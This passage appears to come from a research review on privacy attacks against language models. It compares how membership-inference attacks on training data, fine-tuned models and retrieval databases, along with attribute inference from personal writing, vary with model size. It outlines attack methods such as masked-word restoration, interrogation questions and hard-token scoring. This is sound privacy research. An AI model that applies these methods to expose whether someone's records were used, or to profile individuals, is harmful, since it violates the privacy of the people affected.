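Duan and colleagues took members from the Pile's training set and non-members from its test set, so both came from the same sources and periods. They removed non-members that duplicated training text and cut every text to at most 200 words. The table gives the AUC for the smallest and largest models in their main comparison, both trained on a deduplicated version of the Pile.

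| Text | Loss, 160M → 12B | Min-K%, 160M → 12B | Reference, 160M → 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 0.497 → 0.516 | 0.503 → 0.521 | 0.497 → 0.582 |
| Wikipedia | 0.504 → 0.516 | 0.488 → 0.517 | 0.515 → 0.579 |
| Medical papers (PubMed Central) | 0.500 → 0.506 | 0.504 → 0.512 | 0.516 → 0.559 |
| arXiv papers | 0.507 → 0.527 | 0.501 → 0.530 | 0.486 → 0.555 |
| Hacker News discussions | 0.492 → 0.518 | 0.497 → 0.533 | 0.490 → 0.565 |
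| Mathematics problems | 0.490 → 0.485 | 0.493 → 0.495 | 0.523 → 0.512 |
| GitHub code | 0.638 → 0.678 | 0.634 → 0.683 | 0.591 → 0.559 |
| Whole Pile | 0.502 → 0.513 | 0.506 → 0.521 | 0.511 → 0.558 |

Most scores stayed close to chance, but they tended to rise with model size. Across the full Pile, a 75-fold increase in parameters raised the loss attack's AUC by 0.011 and the reference attack's by 0.047. Hayes and colleagues found the same upward trend in models of different sizes trained on the same data.

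The reference attack may exaggerate the trend. Its reference model had 3 billion parameters, so it is a poor guide to which text is hard for a 160M model to predict. This can't explain the whole rise, though, because the AUC kept rising from 0.530 at 2.8 billion parameters to 0.558 at 12 billion.

Mathematics problems showed no useful trend. GitHub was an exception because its AUC was well above chance even for small models and peaked at 2.8 billion parameters (0.707 for the loss attack) before falling. The 2.8B model also behaved unlike the others when Duan and colleagues attacked it at different stages of training, so the peak may be peculiar to that model.

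The high scores for code are harder to explain. Duan and colleagues measured what share of a non-member's 7-grams, or strings of seven consecutive words, also occurred in the training data. The average was 32.5% for Wikipedia, 72.8% for mathematics and 76.9% for GitHub. More overlap generally makes membership harder to detect, so code should have been one of the hardest cases. Removing duplicates may be one cause. If most code files resemble something in the training data, deleting the closest matches leaves an unusual set of non-members.

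Training data also mattered at a fixed model size. For most of the Pythia models, the reference attack's AUC rose sharply within the first few thousand training steps and then declined as the model saw more text, even though the researchers always drew members from the most recent 100 steps. Across another family of models, the AUC rose roughly linearly with the number of epochs each model was trained for.

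A low score in these tests does not rule out that the model leaks the text's content. When Duan and colleagues changed a small fraction of the tokens in a member, the attacks classified the altered version as a non-member, often more confidently than they did real non-members. Someone worried about a model leaking a medical record would presumably also worry about it leaking a lightly reworded copy.

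### Repeating the test thousands of times

Chen, Han and Miyao (2025), in *A Statistical and Multi-Perspective Revisiting of the Membership Inference Attack*, argued that no single sample can represent a corpus as large as the Pile. They ran most attacks 5,760 times, varying the kind of text, its length, how they selected or cut it, the random seed and the model. They attacked six Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters and three OLMo models with 1 to 13 billion.

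Most AUCs were between 0.50 and 0.52. They generally rose with size, with the clearest increase between 1 and 2.8 billion parameters for Pythia and between 1 and 7 billion for OLMo. The researchers also counted the tests in which the AUC exceeded 0.55. For Pythia the counts were:

| Attack | 410M | 2.8B | 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 12 | 20 | 30 |
| Zlib | 12 | 22 | 47 |
| Min-K% | 12 | 25 | 48 |
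| Min-K%++ | 11 | 94 | 173 |
| Reference | 12 | 12 | 11 |
| SaMIA (generated text only) | 37 | 37 | 34 |
| CDD (generated text only) | 17 | 12 | 6 |

If the tests were spread evenly over the six Pythia sizes, there were 810 at each size, so Min-K%++ exceeded 0.55 in about 1% of tests at 410M and 21% at 12B. Some of these results must be luck, because with 100 members and 100 non-members, the smallest sample the researchers allowed, an attack no better than guessing would exceed 0.55 about one time in nine. But luck alone would not produce sixteen times as many high scores at 12B as at 410M.

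The trend did not extend to every attack. SaMIA and CDD, which compare a text's real continuation with what the model writes and don't use token probabilities, did not do better on larger models. Neither did the reference attack, although it had shown the largest rise in Duan and colleagues' results. An attacker who sees only a chatbot's replies could therefore find no effect of size, while an attacker with token probabilities finds one on the same models.

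The two studies also disagree about code. Chen and colleagues got their best results on Wikipedia and court opinions and found code and mathematics harder, which they attribute to a narrower range of tokens. The loss attack never exceeded 0.585 in their Pythia tests, but Duan and colleagues measured 0.678 on GitHub. The high scores for code are therefore more likely to come from Duan's GitHub sample than from code in general.

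Attacks usually worked better with longer texts and greater differences between members and non-members, although the strength of the relationship varied by attack. Of the three selection methods, cutting texts to a fixed length gave the worst results. Duan and colleagues used this method, so their figures may be slightly low, but most of the new results were also close to guessing.

An attacker also has to choose a threshold for separating members from non-members, a difficulty that AUC does not measure. The best threshold changed with both model size and the kind of text, so one chosen on a small model may not work on a large one.

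### A size trend caused by dates

Earlier work had reported much higher scores and a clearer effect of size. The 2023 paper that introduced Min-K% used WikiMIA, a test set in which the members are Wikipedia articles from before a cutoff date and the non-members are articles from after it. On this test, Min-K% did better against the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model than against the 7-billion-parameter one.

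An attack can succeed on such a test just by telling old text from new, and a larger model may make this easier. It has learned more about the people, places and events of the period its training data covers, which helps it predict articles about them, even ones it never trained on. This knowledge doesn't help it predict the name of a politician who became known a year later. Min-K% is especially sensitive to this difference because it uses only the least likely tokens, which in a new article often include such names.

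For example, suppose that neither of two models trained on any of the test articles, and that losses follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.25:

| | Average loss, old articles | Average loss, new articles | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 2.60 | 2.70 | 0.61 |
| Large model | 2.10 | 2.35 | 0.76 |

The AUC rises by 0.15 even though neither model has memorized any article. A researcher who labelled the old articles "members" would conclude that the larger model leaks more.

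Duan and colleagues attribute the earlier success to such differences between periods, noting that later articles share fewer strings with the training data. When they tested Wikipedia members and non-members from the same period, the AUC of Min-K% rose only from 0.488 to 0.517 across a 75-fold range of model sizes. They used different models, so this doesn't prove that the whole LLaMA trend was false. Some of that trend may reflect memorization, but a test set split by date cannot show how much.

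A simple check is to train a classifier on the words of the texts, without access to the model. If it can separate members from non-members, the two groups differ in some way besides membership. Chen, Du and colleagues (2026) ran this check in *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models*. On three datasets from which they had drawn both groups in the same way, the classifier scored between 0.49 and 0.50, about chance, as expected.

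### Stronger attacks on fine-tuned models

Researchers who fine-tune a model themselves can split a dataset at random, train on one half and keep the other as non-members. They can also use the base model as a reference. Membership is easier to detect in this setting, and several attacks from 2026 detect it better than the average loss does.

Chen, Du and colleagues examined why a text's average loss is a poor test of membership. After they fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B on 10,000 synthetic lessons, the loss per token fell by an average of 0.393 on members and 0.331 on non-members, so most of the improvement came from learning the subject rather than from memorizing particular lessons. The largest drops were on specialist terms found in both groups. A few such terms can dominate a text's average and hide the smaller differences that reveal membership.

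The WBC attack slides short windows over the text and counts how many have a lower loss under the fine-tuned model than under the base model, regardless of the size of the difference. Across eleven datasets, its average AUC was 0.839, compared with 0.754 for the best earlier attack. At a 1% false positive rate, it caught 14.6% of members instead of 5.2%.

Jawad, Xiao and Wu (2026), in *What Hard Tokens Reveal*, count individual tokens instead. Their attack, HT-MIA, selects the $K$ tokens in a text to which the fine-tuned model gives the lowest probabilities. $K$ is 20% of the text's length, but at least 20 and at most 30. The score is the share of these tokens that became more likely after fine-tuning:

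$$S(x) = \frac{\text{number of the } K \text{ tokens with } p_{\text{fine-tuned}} > p_{\text{base}}}{K}$$

In one example with clinical notes, about 91% of the member's hard tokens became more likely, compared with 70% of the non-member's. The attack works poorly if the two models split text into tokens differently, because their probabilities then apply to different tokens.

Jawad and colleagues compared sizes by fine-tuning all the weights of Llama 3.1 8B and 70B for one pass over 79,057 synthetic clinical notes. The ratio attack in the table divides the fine-tuned model's loss by the base model's.

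| Attack | AUC, 8B | AUC, 70B | Members caught at 1% false positives, 8B | Same, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.639 | 0.658 | 4.1% | 5.2% |
| Zlib | 0.681 | 0.681 | 5.4% | 5.4% |
| Min-K%++ | 0.606 | 0.632 | 3.4% | 4.3% |
| Ratio | 0.684 | 0.733 | 4.92% | 12.20% |
| HT-MIA | 0.741 | 0.774 | 12.42% | 6.64% |

At a 1% false positive rate, HT-MIA was the best attack on the 8B model, but the much simpler ratio attack was best on the 70B model. An auditor using only HT-MIA would conclude that the larger model exposes about half as many people as the smaller one, or two and a half times as many if they used only the ratio attack. Running both attacks and keeping the better result for each model would almost eliminate the difference (12.42% against 12.20%).

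HT-MIA's scoring may explain part of its decline. It scores any text longer than 150 tokens using 30 tokens, so only 31 scores are possible and many texts tie, which makes it hard to separate the most suspicious 1%. In a test on GPT-2, using five tokens or fewer reduced the share of members caught at that 1% cutoff to almost zero. Repeating the attack on the 70B model with more tokens would show whether ties contributed to the decline.

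With almost 80,000 non-members, sampling error is too small to matter, but each size was trained only once. When Jawad and colleagues fine-tuned a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model with three different seeds, HT-MIA's AUC was 0.884, 0.828 and 0.827. The differences in AUC between the two Llama models are smaller than that range. The scores of all five attacks in the seed test rose and fell together and stayed in the same order, so rankings may vary less between runs than scores do. But that test measured only AUC, and the reversal between 8B and 70B is at a low false positive rate.

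The comparison also leaves out WBC and EZ-MIA, which often beat HT-MIA on smaller models. The ranking of these three attacks also depends on the model. On the same clinical notes, EZ-MIA had the highest AUC of the three against Llama 3.2 1B (0.779) and the lowest against the 0.6B Qwen model (0.670).

The choice of text again made a larger difference than model size. HT-MIA's AUC against Llama 3.2 1B was 0.735 on these clinical notes and 0.923 on film reviews. With 70 billion parameters, the AUC on the clinical notes rose only to 0.774. The true effect of size could be larger, because the 1B model was trained with a learning rate five times as high as the other two, which probably increased its memorization.

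### Full fine-tuning and adapters

Many developers train a LoRA adapter instead of changing all the weights of a large model. To a weight matrix $W$ with $d$ rows and $k$ columns, the adapter adds the product of two narrow matrices:

$$W' = W + sBA$$

Here $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns, and $s$ is a fixed scaling factor. Training changes $r(d+k)$ numbers instead of $dk$. With $r = 16$ and a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, this is about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

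In *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models*, Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski (2026) used EZ-MIA to compare the two methods. They fine-tuned three models on 10,000 news texts of 128 tokens for up to three passes.

| Model | AUC, full | AUC, LoRA | Members caught at 1% false positives, full | Same, LoRA | Members caught at 0.1% false positives, full | Same, LoRA |
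|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124M) | 0.993 | 0.553 | 82.6% | 1.5% | 33.1% | 0.1% |
| GPT-2-XL (1.5B) | 0.998 | 0.835 | 98.6% | 7.7% | 96.1% | 1.1% |
| Llama-2 (7B) | 0.999 | 0.840 | 99.0% | 17.6% | 98.1% | 4.3% |

At a 1% false positive rate, the attack identified 55 times as many members after full fine-tuning as after LoRA for the smallest model, and about 6 times as many for the largest. Ilić and colleagues conclude that the fine-tuning method, rather than model size, mainly determines risk. Their results support this for the choice between full fine-tuning and LoRA at these sizes, but size still mattered within each method. At a 0.1% false positive rate, the share of members identified after full fine-tuning almost tripled between 124 million and 1.5 billion parameters. The AUC barely shows this increase because it was already close to 1.

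Model size also had an indirect effect with LoRA, because the same rank $r$ produces a larger adapter on a model with wider matrices and more layers. Llama-2 therefore had more trainable parameters in which to store the same 10,000 texts. These results can't separate the effect of a larger base model from that of a larger adapter.

LoRA's advantage may come partly from the training settings. Ilić and colleagues used the same learning rate for both methods, while developers often choose a higher one for LoRA. Some of the adapters, especially the one on GPT-2, may have learned less from the data. A fairer comparison would train both versions until they predicted new text equally well. The researchers also tested only one value of $r$, so a larger adapter might leak considerably more.

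Comparing models fine-tuned by different methods can create another false size trend. In their main experiments, Ilić and colleagues fully fine-tuned GPT-2 but used LoRA for larger models to save computing power. On Wikipedia text, EZ-MIA identified 66.3% of members for GPT-2 and 9.4% for Llama-2, which is 56 times larger. Llama-2 leaked more than GPT-2 in every comparison that used the same method for both, so its lower figure here is not evidence that larger models are safer.

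### Differences between model families

A larger model from another family can leak less, even with the same kind of adapter. Ilić and colleagues fine-tuned three newer models with LoRA on medical abstracts, emails and German web pages. The table shows EZ-MIA's AUC, with the share of members identified at a 1% false positive rate in parentheses.

| Model | Medical abstracts | Enron emails | German web pages |
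|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 0.701 (4.6%) | 0.721 (1.8%) | 0.753 (7.1%) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.952 (46.4%) | 0.886 (3.3%) | 0.813 (9.3%) |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.721 (6.5%) | 0.871 (3.4%) | 0.792 (7.4%) |

On medical abstracts, the reference-based attack identified about seven times as many members for the 8B model as for the 14B model. The loss attack, which uses no reference model, also worked better on the 8B model (AUC 0.719 against 0.552), so the gap does not come only from the choice of reference. The models differ in pretraining data, architecture and earlier post-training, and this experiment cannot show which of these caused the gap. On emails, the two models were almost equally vulnerable.

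Differences like these make it risky to explain a gap between two families by their parameter counts. In *Pop Quiz Attack*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned six models and tested membership by asking four multiple-choice questions about each text. Their attack had an average AUC of 0.950 against GPT-4o and 0.832 against Vicuna-7b, and they attribute the difference to GPT-4o's greater size. But the two models also have different developers and training data, and OpenAI controls how customers can fine-tune GPT-4o. Skill at answering questions could also matter, since a model may have stored a fact from a text and still choose the wrong option.

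## Membership inference against a document database attached to a model

In retrieval-augmented generation, an attacker can run membership inference on the document database instead of the training data. The attacker has a document, such as a patient's record, and wants to know whether the database contains it.

Unlike training data, documents in the database leave no traces in the model's parameters. In *Riddle Me This! Stealthy Membership Inference for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Naseh, Peng and colleagues (2025) therefore warn that earlier conclusions about language models may not apply to these systems. Parameter count should matter less, because the model mainly relays what the search component finds.

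The model can still affect the result in two opposing ways. It has to use the document and follow the attacker's instructions closely enough to reveal something specific, which larger models tend to do better. But a model that already knows the subject may answer correctly without the document, making a document outside the database appear to be in it. Larger models also tend to know more, so it is hard to predict which effect will be stronger.

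### Comparing answers and restoring masked words

Makhlouf and colleagues tested two attacks. In S2MIA, which Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Generating Is Believing*, the attacker splits a document in two, sends one part as a query, and checks how closely the system's answer matches the document. For a question-and-answer pair, the attacker sends the question and holds back the answer. If the database contains the pair, the search component should find it and the system's answer should resemble it.

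The attack measures resemblance with BLEU, a score based on the words and short phrases that two texts share. It also uses the answer's perplexity, a measure of the model's uncertainty that should be lower when the right text is in the context. A classifier trained on known members and non-members combines the two scores. Calculating perplexity requires token probabilities, which many chatbots do not provide. Without perplexity, the AUC in one of Li and colleagues' tests fell from 0.892 to 0.751.

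*Mask-based Membership Inference Attacks for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Liu, Zhang and Long, 2024) introduces an attack called MBMIA. The attacker runs a separate language model over a document and removes the words it ranks as least likely, because these are hard to guess. The attacker then sends the rest of the document to the system and asks it to fill the gaps. The membership score is the share of removed words that the system restores exactly.

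One example is a parent's message to a doctor about a baby with diarrhoea, and the doctor's reply. When the database contained this exchange, the system restored all ten missing words. When it did not, the system got only "week" right. It wrote "diaper" for "nappy" and "fever" for "temperature", which are sensible guesses. S2MIA failed on the same exchange. The system gave reasonable medical advice either way, and the similarity score was 0.877 with the exchange in the database and 0.883 without it.

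### S2MIA by dataset, model and setting

Makhlouf and colleagues started from a standard setup with Llama-2-7b and NQ-Open, a set of real Google queries with short answers from Wikipedia. They then changed one factor at a time. The last column gives the range in their summary of the results, which often differs from the range in their detailed tables.

| Factor | Lowest AUC | Highest AUC | Range | Range in summary |
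|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset | 0.577 (TriviaQA) | 0.895 (SQuAD) | 0.318 | 0.196 |
| Share of the dataset used | 0.472 (25%) | 0.690 (100%) | 0.218 | 0.212 |
| Language model | 0.519 (Qwen2-1.5B) | 0.677 (Llama-2-7b) | 0.158 | 0.123 |
| Share of samples that are members | 0.656 (80%) | 0.799 (60%) | 0.143 | 0.143 |
| Embedding model, used for search | 0.650 | 0.734 | 0.084 | 0.064 |
| Prompt style | 0.570 | 0.624 | 0.054 | 0.054 |

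Makhlouf and colleagues conclude that the choice of language model has less influence than the share of members. This is true of the summary ranges but not of the detailed results, where the dataset had by far the largest effect.

The five language models did not line up by size:

| Model | AUC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 0.554 | 60% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.519 | 65% |
| Gemma-2B | 0.588 | 46% |
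| Mistral-7B | 0.561 | 60% |
| Llama-2-7b | 0.677 | 59% |

Membership inference had a lower AUC against Mistral-7B than against Gemma-2B, a model less than a third the size. Qwen2-1.5B was the hardest model to attack by AUC but the easiest by accuracy.

### The same setup measured six times

Makhlouf and colleagues give no error margins for S2MIA, but their tables allow a rough estimate. All six comparisons include what appears to be the same standard setup, with AUCs of 0.620, 0.656, 0.662, 0.670, 0.677 and 0.690. These values have a mean of 0.663, a standard deviation of 0.024 and a range of 0.07, so a difference of less than 0.07 between two settings could easily be noise.

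By this standard, the gap of 0.027 between Mistral-7B and Gemma-2B is too small to show a real difference, as are the other gaps among the four lowest-scoring models. But Llama-2-7b seems easier to attack. Its average over the six measurements is 0.075 above Gemma-2B's score and about 0.10 above Mistral-7B's. If the model comparison had produced Llama-2-7b's lowest result, 0.620, only the gap to Qwen2-1.5B would have exceeded 0.07. Llama-2-7b and Mistral-7B are about the same size, so size can't explain the difference between them.

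No two prompt styles differ by more than 0.07. Among the embedding models, only the gaps between the best and the two lowest-scoring ones exceed 0.07, and only slightly. The effects of the share of members and the share of the dataset used are large enough to take more seriously. Makhlouf and colleagues suggest that a larger database gives the model richer context, but they did not test this explanation.

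The choice of test documents adds error beyond the random variation between runs. The reported accuracy and precision figures are all consistent with a test on just 50 members and 50 non-members. At that size, an AUC of about 0.66 has a standard error of roughly 0.05 from the choice of documents alone. The six measurements vary less than that, probably because they share many of the same documents. Different datasets can't share documents, so comparisons between them need a wider margin. SQuAD (0.895) and HotpotQA (0.858) are still clearly above NQ-Open and TriviaQA, but the gap of 0.085 between NQ-Open and TriviaQA could be chance.

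### Why the datasets might differ

A possible reason is that the model can answer some datasets' questions better than others' without the database. This is conjecture, because Makhlouf and colleagues did not run the questions without it. TriviaQA contains trivia questions and NQ-Open contains questions people commonly search for, so a language model may have learned many of the answers in training. It would then answer correctly whether or not the database contained the pair. SQuAD's questions are about particular passages, and HotpotQA's require facts from several documents, so the retrieved text probably matters more for these two datasets.

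Similar documents could also make the membership signal less reliable. *DCMI* (2025) points out that the search component may return text that resembles the target without being identical to it. A query about a document outside the database would then get a good answer from a related document inside it. How often this happens depends on how repetitive the database is, which Makhlouf and colleagues did not measure for the four datasets.

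Li and colleagues' original results give some support to the idea about prior knowledge. They compared Llama-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, which tests the effect of size better than a comparison across model families. They used 2,000 samples to evaluate two versions of the S2MIA attack, one with fixed thresholds and one with a trained classifier.

| Dataset and version | Llama-2-7b | Llama-2-13b |
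|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, thresholds | 0.892 | 0.877 |
| Natural Questions, classifier | 0.878 | 0.893 |
| TriviaQA, thresholds | 0.885 | 0.765 |
| TriviaQA, classifier | 0.871 | 0.794 |

On Natural Questions, model size made no consistent difference. On TriviaQA, the larger model was harder to attack, as expected if it already knew more of the answers. Asking the system directly whether a text is in its context also worked less well on the larger model, with an AUC of 0.781 compared with 0.821 on the smaller one. That attack doesn't depend on the model's knowledge of trivia, so prior knowledge is probably not the whole explanation.

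These AUCs are also much higher than those of Makhlouf and colleagues. On TriviaQA, Makhlouf and colleagues got 0.577 for Llama-2-7b, while Li and colleagues got 0.871 and 0.885. The search component is unlikely to be the main cause of the difference, because when Li and colleagues tried two search components on Natural Questions, the AUC changed by at most 0.035. Repeating the attack on the same model changed the result by far more than nearly doubling the model's size did.

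### The mask attack at its ceiling

In the mask-based attack, Makhlouf and colleagues usually masked ten words in a document and called it a member if the system restored at least half of them. The AUC was between 0.989 and 1.000 in most settings. It hardly changed with the kind of document, the search component or the number of documents retrieved.

They also report F1, the measure in Morris and colleagues' scaling law, at one particular cutoff. In terms of counts, it is

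$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

Here $TP$ is the number of members caught, $FP$ the number of non-members wrongly accused and $FN$ the number of members missed. The reported F1 scores fit a test with 50 members and 50 non-members, so it is possible to work out the errors behind them:

| Model | AUC | F1 | Members caught, of 50 | False alarms, of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.000 | 0.943 | 50 | 6 |
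| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.999 | 0.893 | 50 | 12 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.995 | 0.877 | 50 | 14 |
| GPT-4o | 0.998 | 0.787 | 50 | 27 |
| Phi-3 | 0.910 | 0.718 | 28 | 0 |
| Mistral | 0.714 | 0.771 | 32 | 1 |

The attack had a higher F1 against Llama-3.1-8B than against the 70B model, and a higher F1 against GPT-4o-mini than against GPT-4o, which is presumably larger. It identified every document that was in the database for all four models. Its F1 was lower against the larger models only because they restored at least five of the ten missing words in more documents that the database did not contain. A stronger model is probably better at guessing missing words from the surrounding text.

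F1 can change while AUC stays at its maximum because AUC depends only on the order of the scores. For Llama-3.1-8B, every member scored higher than every non-member, so the AUC was exactly 1, but the cutoff was too low and six non-members scored above it. When Makhlouf and colleagues raised the cutoff for GPT-4o-mini from 50% to 70%, false alarms fell from 14 to 3 and F1 rose from 0.877 to 0.971. At 90% there were no false alarms, but the attack missed 12 members. An attacker could make the same adjustment for GPT-4o, so its low F1 does not mean it protects a database better.

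The gap between the two GPT models is too large to be variation between runs, because the standard GPT-4o-mini setup appears seven times in the results, always with 13 to 15 false alarms. The gap between 6 and 12 for the Llama models is less certain, since a different choice of 50 non-members could easily have produced it.

The AUC scores are also too close to the maximum to show whether larger models are easier to attack. With 50 members and 50 non-members, there are 2,500 pairs of one member and one non-member, and an AUC of 0.995 means the attack put about 12 of them in the wrong order. For the four Llama and GPT models, the number of wrong pairs ranged from 0 to about 12. For GPT-4o-mini alone, it ranged from about 7 to 17 across the seven repeats. If the small model already scores 1.000, a larger one can't score higher, however much more vulnerable it is. A trend could appear only in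 a harder test. With three masked words instead of ten, for instance, the AUC for GPT-4o-mini was 0.903, but Makhlouf and colleagues did not try this on the other models.

Their search component also made the test easy, because it found every member. In Liu and colleagues' original test on doctor-patient conversations, the search component found only 87% of members. The attack can't detect a member that the search component misses, so even a perfect model would have had an AUC of about 0.935 (0.87 plus half of 0.13). The measured AUC was 0.88, also with GPT-4o-mini.

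Phi-3 and Mistral scored below the ceiling even though the search component always found the document. Makhlouf and colleagues suggest that some models follow the required answer format less consistently and reproduce exact words less often. Similar F1 scores can also reflect different types of error. The attacks on Mistral and GPT-4o scored nearly the same, but the attack on Mistral missed 18 members and produced one false positive, while the attack on GPT-4o missed none and produced 27 false positives.

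### Two larger tests of the same four models

*Five Queries Are Enough* (Nguyen, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared four models from different developers, using 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members from each of three collections of scientific and medical documents. Naseh and colleagues had already tested the same models on the same collections with the same sample sizes. With samples of this size, differences of more than about 0.03 are unlikely to come from the choice of documents.

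Both teams also ran the Interrogation Attack, which Naseh and colleagues designed to resemble ordinary use. The attacker asks yes-or-no questions that are hard to answer without the document and counts the correct answers, subtracting a penalty for each "I don't know". In MEntA, Nguyen and colleagues' own attack, the attacker asks five open questions and uses another model to check whether the document supports the answers. The table gives the AUCs on NFCorpus, a medical collection.

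| Attack and study | Gemma2-2B | CommandR-7B | Llama3.1-8B | Phi4-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masks, Nguyen and colleagues | 0.522 | 0.708 | 0.827 | 0.874 |
| Masks, Naseh and colleagues | 0.710 | 0.741 | 0.852 | 0.793 |
| S2MIA, Nguyen and colleagues | 0.674 | 0.489 | 0.515 | 0.711 |
| S2MIA, Naseh and colleagues | 0.759 | 0.687 | 0.753 | 0.790 |
| Interrogation, 5 questions, Nguyen and colleagues | 0.627 | 0.778 | 0.808 | 0.756 |
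| Interrogation, 30 questions, Naseh and colleagues | 0.984 | 0.991 | 0.966 | 0.992 |
| MEntA, Nguyen and colleagues | 0.836 | 0.973 | 0.935 | 0.989 |

Nguyen and colleagues found that the mask-based attack worked better with each increase in model size on all three collections. This is the clearest size trend for any attack on a document database, but the attack also changed with the model. Each system's own model chose the words to mask, so the larger models may also have made better choices. Naseh and colleagues used one small model to choose the masks for every system. They found the 8B model easier to attack than the 14B model on all three collections, although the 2B model was still the hardest.

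S2MIA shows no such trend. In both studies and on all three collections, its AUC was higher for the 2B model than for the 7B and 8B models, though sometimes by less than 0.01. But at a 1% false positive rate, Naseh and colleagues' version caught 2 to 7% of members for the 2B model and 15 to 21% for Llama3.1-8B, so an attacker can confidently identify several times as many documents when the system uses the larger model.

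The 2B model's apparent safety under the Interrogation Attack also depends on how many questions the attacker asks. The attack's AUC against it was 0.627 with five questions and 0.984 with thirty. Other differences between the studies, such as the search component, may have contributed to this gap, but Naseh and colleagues also found that asking more questions made the attack stronger when they changed nothing else.

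Processing steps outside the model can affect an attack's success as much as the choice of model. Naseh and colleagues had GPT-4o rephrase every query before it reached the search component, as some commercial systems do. This step lowered the AUC of the mask-based attack on Llama3.1-8B from 0.989 to 0.852 on NFCorpus. That drop of 0.137 is about as large as the gap between the 2B and 8B models when both systems rephrased queries.

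Llama3.1-8B was the hardest of the four models to attack with thirty questions, and Naseh and colleagues traced this to its prior knowledge. When they asked it the same questions without any documents, it answered most of those about TREC-COVID, a collection of coronavirus research. It also correctly answered 23 of 30 about one NFCorpus document that was not in the database. They suspect that its training data included TREC-COVID or similar data. Unrelated documents in the prompt made its answers worse, which did not happen with Gemma2-2B or Phi4-14B. The attack's false alarms therefore depended partly on what Llama3.1-8B had learned in training and how much irrelevant text worsened its answers, neither of which can be inferred from its parameter count.

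## Guessing personal attributes from what people write

Attribute inference needs only the person's own writing and a capable model, whereas membership inference and data extraction look for something that a system has stored. An attacker inferring attributes doesn't have to train anything. *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (2026) describes an attacker who takes an existing model and improves only the prompt.

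Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Memorization*, give an example of the clues that the model has to read. The writer of an invented comment remembers watching the 1969 moon landing at the age of six. The writer adds that seeing Neil Armstrong on the moon was a huge thing for someone from Ohio. A reader can infer that

1. the writer was born in about 1963;
2. the writer was therefore about 60 in 2023, when the researchers published the example;
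3. the writer probably grew up in Ohio.

In a harder version, the writer mentions first grade instead of an age, so the reader also has to know that American first graders are about six. Other clues require more knowledge but no arithmetic. A complaint about waiting to make a "hook turn" on the way to work suggests Melbourne only to a reader who knows that drivers there make this unusual turn.

### GPT-4 and Llama-2 on Reddit profiles

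Staab and colleagues collected 520 Reddit profiles and labelled by hand whatever they could infer about eight attributes: age, sex, location, birthplace, education, occupation, income and relationship status. They then gave nine models each profile's comments and asked for three guesses at each attribute. GPT-4's first guess was right 85.5% of the time, and at least one of its three guesses was right 95.2% of the time. The researchers estimate that it did the work at a hundredth of the cost of human labellers and in 1/240 of the time.

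Within the Llama-2 family, accuracy rose from 51% with 7 billion parameters to 66% with 70 billion. Memorization doesn't explain these results. When the researchers gave models the beginnings of 720 of the longer comments, the continuations closely matched the originals only in things like well-known jokes and website addresses. They could not run this check on the Claude models.

The 85.5% figure for GPT-4 covers only the 1,066 attributes that a human labeller had inferred with reasonable confidence, out of 4,160 possible ones (eight for each profile). The comments came from forums that the researchers had chosen as likely to reveal personal details. The figure therefore does not mean that GPT-4 could find out most things about most people. An answer counted as right if it agreed with the labeller, who had seen the forum names and could use a search engine for the hardest cases.

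### Newer models and other kinds of text

For privacy reasons, Staab and colleagues released 525 invented texts instead of the Reddit profiles. Each text is a reply to a chatbot's question and hints at one attribute. GPT-4 guessed 73.7% of these attributes correctly. In an earlier version of their paper, Makhlouf and colleagues tested newer models on the same texts. The average accuracy of the first guess was 67.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 68.7% for Gemini-3. This is weak evidence that progress has stopped, because GPT-4 had also seen the question that each text answered, and the scoring may have differed.

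The invented texts are also an imperfect substitute for real posts. In the moon landing comment, the writer's father picks them up from school to watch the landing, which took place on a Sunday in July. Yukhymenko, Staab and colleagues built a more realistic set in *A Synthetic Dataset for Personal Attribute Inference* (2024) by having language models with invented profiles talk to each other in forum threads. People could barely tell the 7,823 comments from real ones, and tests of 18 models led to the same conclusions as the Reddit study. But *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (2025) points out that these invented users have fewer and much shorter posts than real users do, which leaves an attacker less information to combine.

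Personal attributes are harder to infer from ordinary speech that nobody selected for its clues. In *SPARC*, Tsaprazlis, Yi and colleagues (2026) gave models podcast transcripts and asked whether two speakers had the same sex, age group or accent. They measured the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where false matches and missed matches are equally common. Guessing gives 0.5. For sex, on pairs from different episodes, GPT-5-mini's rate was 0.377 and Llama-3.3-70B's was 0.420. A model that recognized each speaker's sex 75% of the time would make about as many errors on pairs as GPT-5-mini did.

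Results for age were close to chance, perhaps partly because of the labels. Software assigned them by estimating age from the voice, and its estimates matched those of human listeners on only 64% of recordings.

Tsaprazlis and colleagues also tested whether models could tell if two transcripts came from the same speaker. GPT-5-mini and Llama-3.3-70B did clearly better than Qwen3.5-9B, which was about as good as older methods of comparing texts. Cutting the unknown speaker's text to 50 words hurt the strongest models most, narrowing their advantage.

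### Ten models from 7 to 14 billion parameters

In the current version of their paper, Makhlouf and colleagues tested ten models on the 525 invented texts. Gender was the easiest attribute to guess, with an average accuracy of 86.8%, and no model scored below 75%. Age was the hardest, at 38.9%, even though a guess within five years of the true age counted as correct.

Part of this gap comes from the number of possible answers. A random guess between two equally common genders is right half the time, while a random guess among 60 equally likely ages is within five years about 18% of the time. The models did roughly twice as well as that on age, but this is still much weaker than their result on gender.

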